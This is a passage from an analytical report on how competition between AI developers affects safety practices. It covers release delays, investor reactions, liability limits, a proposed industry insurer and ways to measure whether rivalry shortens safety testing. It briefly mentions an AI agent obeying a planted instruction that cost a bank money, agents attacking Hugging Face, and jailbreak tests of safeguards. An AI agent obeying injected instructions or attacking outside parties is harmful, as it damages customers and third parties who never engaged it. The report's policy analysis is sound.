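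Most of these decisions delayed the release of a model, not the development of the next one. While Mythos Preview was off the market, Anthropic's staff could still use it in their work. The six-week postponement does delay development, but it came only after several months of incidents and public alarm, so it is poor evidence that a leader would slow down just because its lead gave it time to. Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead requires companies to hold back development for months, and none is known to have done that.

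### How competition can make companies safer

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. Amodei says that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers. This is his own account and he gives no figures, but Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made the same day Amodei announced his own, fits the pattern.

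Caution may hurt a company's share price less than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

The market gives companies the strongest reason to prevent failures that hurt their own customers. A bank that loses money because an AI agent obeyed a planted instruction can switch suppliers. Switching would not have protected Hugging Face, because agents it had never hired attacked it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that market forces do much less to prevent large accidents that harm outsiders, which matter most here.

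Liability can partly fill the gap, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a botnet caused $300 billion of damage, a court could in principle make a company worth over $1 trillion pay for all of it. If the damage came to $10 trillion, most of the loss would fall on other people, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company no reason to prevent that part.

Trout proposes making the main developers insure themselves against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more. It might do better than a voluntary accord because it would lose money if it overlooked a danger. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, and nobody knows how to price a kind of accident that has never happened. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the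 research.

Concern for reputation can both encourage and discourage safety. Trout points out that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry. A careful company would therefore suffer for a careless rival's mistake, which gives it a reason to demand common standards but also reduces the benefit of its own caution. Safety research has a similar problem, since a company pays for it while its competitors can use the published results for free.

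### Separating rivalry from other causes

A company may shorten its safety tests because a rival is close behind. Even without a rival, it might do so because its tools have improved, its investors want revenue or its leaders think the danger is small. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to know when each frontier model finished training, when staff began using it, when safety testing ended and when the company released it.

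Researchers could then look at how testing times change when a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. If companies cut testing of their upcoming models, and cut it most where the new rival was closest, competition would be the likely cause. If testing times fell steadily regardless of what rivals did, better tools or growing confidence would be a better explanation. Researchers would also need to know how many serious problems each round of testing found, because a shorter test that finds just as many is no worse.

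The same comparison would work for compute and staff. A company could report each month how much compute went to safety research, testing and making models more capable, using definitions it could not change. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could collect these figures and publish them after a delay, so rivals would learn little about current projects. For China, outsiders could at least repeat CAISI's jailbreak test on each new model to see whether safeguards weaken when a company falls further behind, or strengthen when its government starts punishing such failures.

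The experiment needs a similar control in which some participants play alone for the same average reward, with the prize depending on their own progress instead of a rival's. If they chose Unsafe just as often, the temptation would come from the payoffs. If they were much more careful, Fernández Domingos and Han would have their first direct evidence that having a rival made people take risks.
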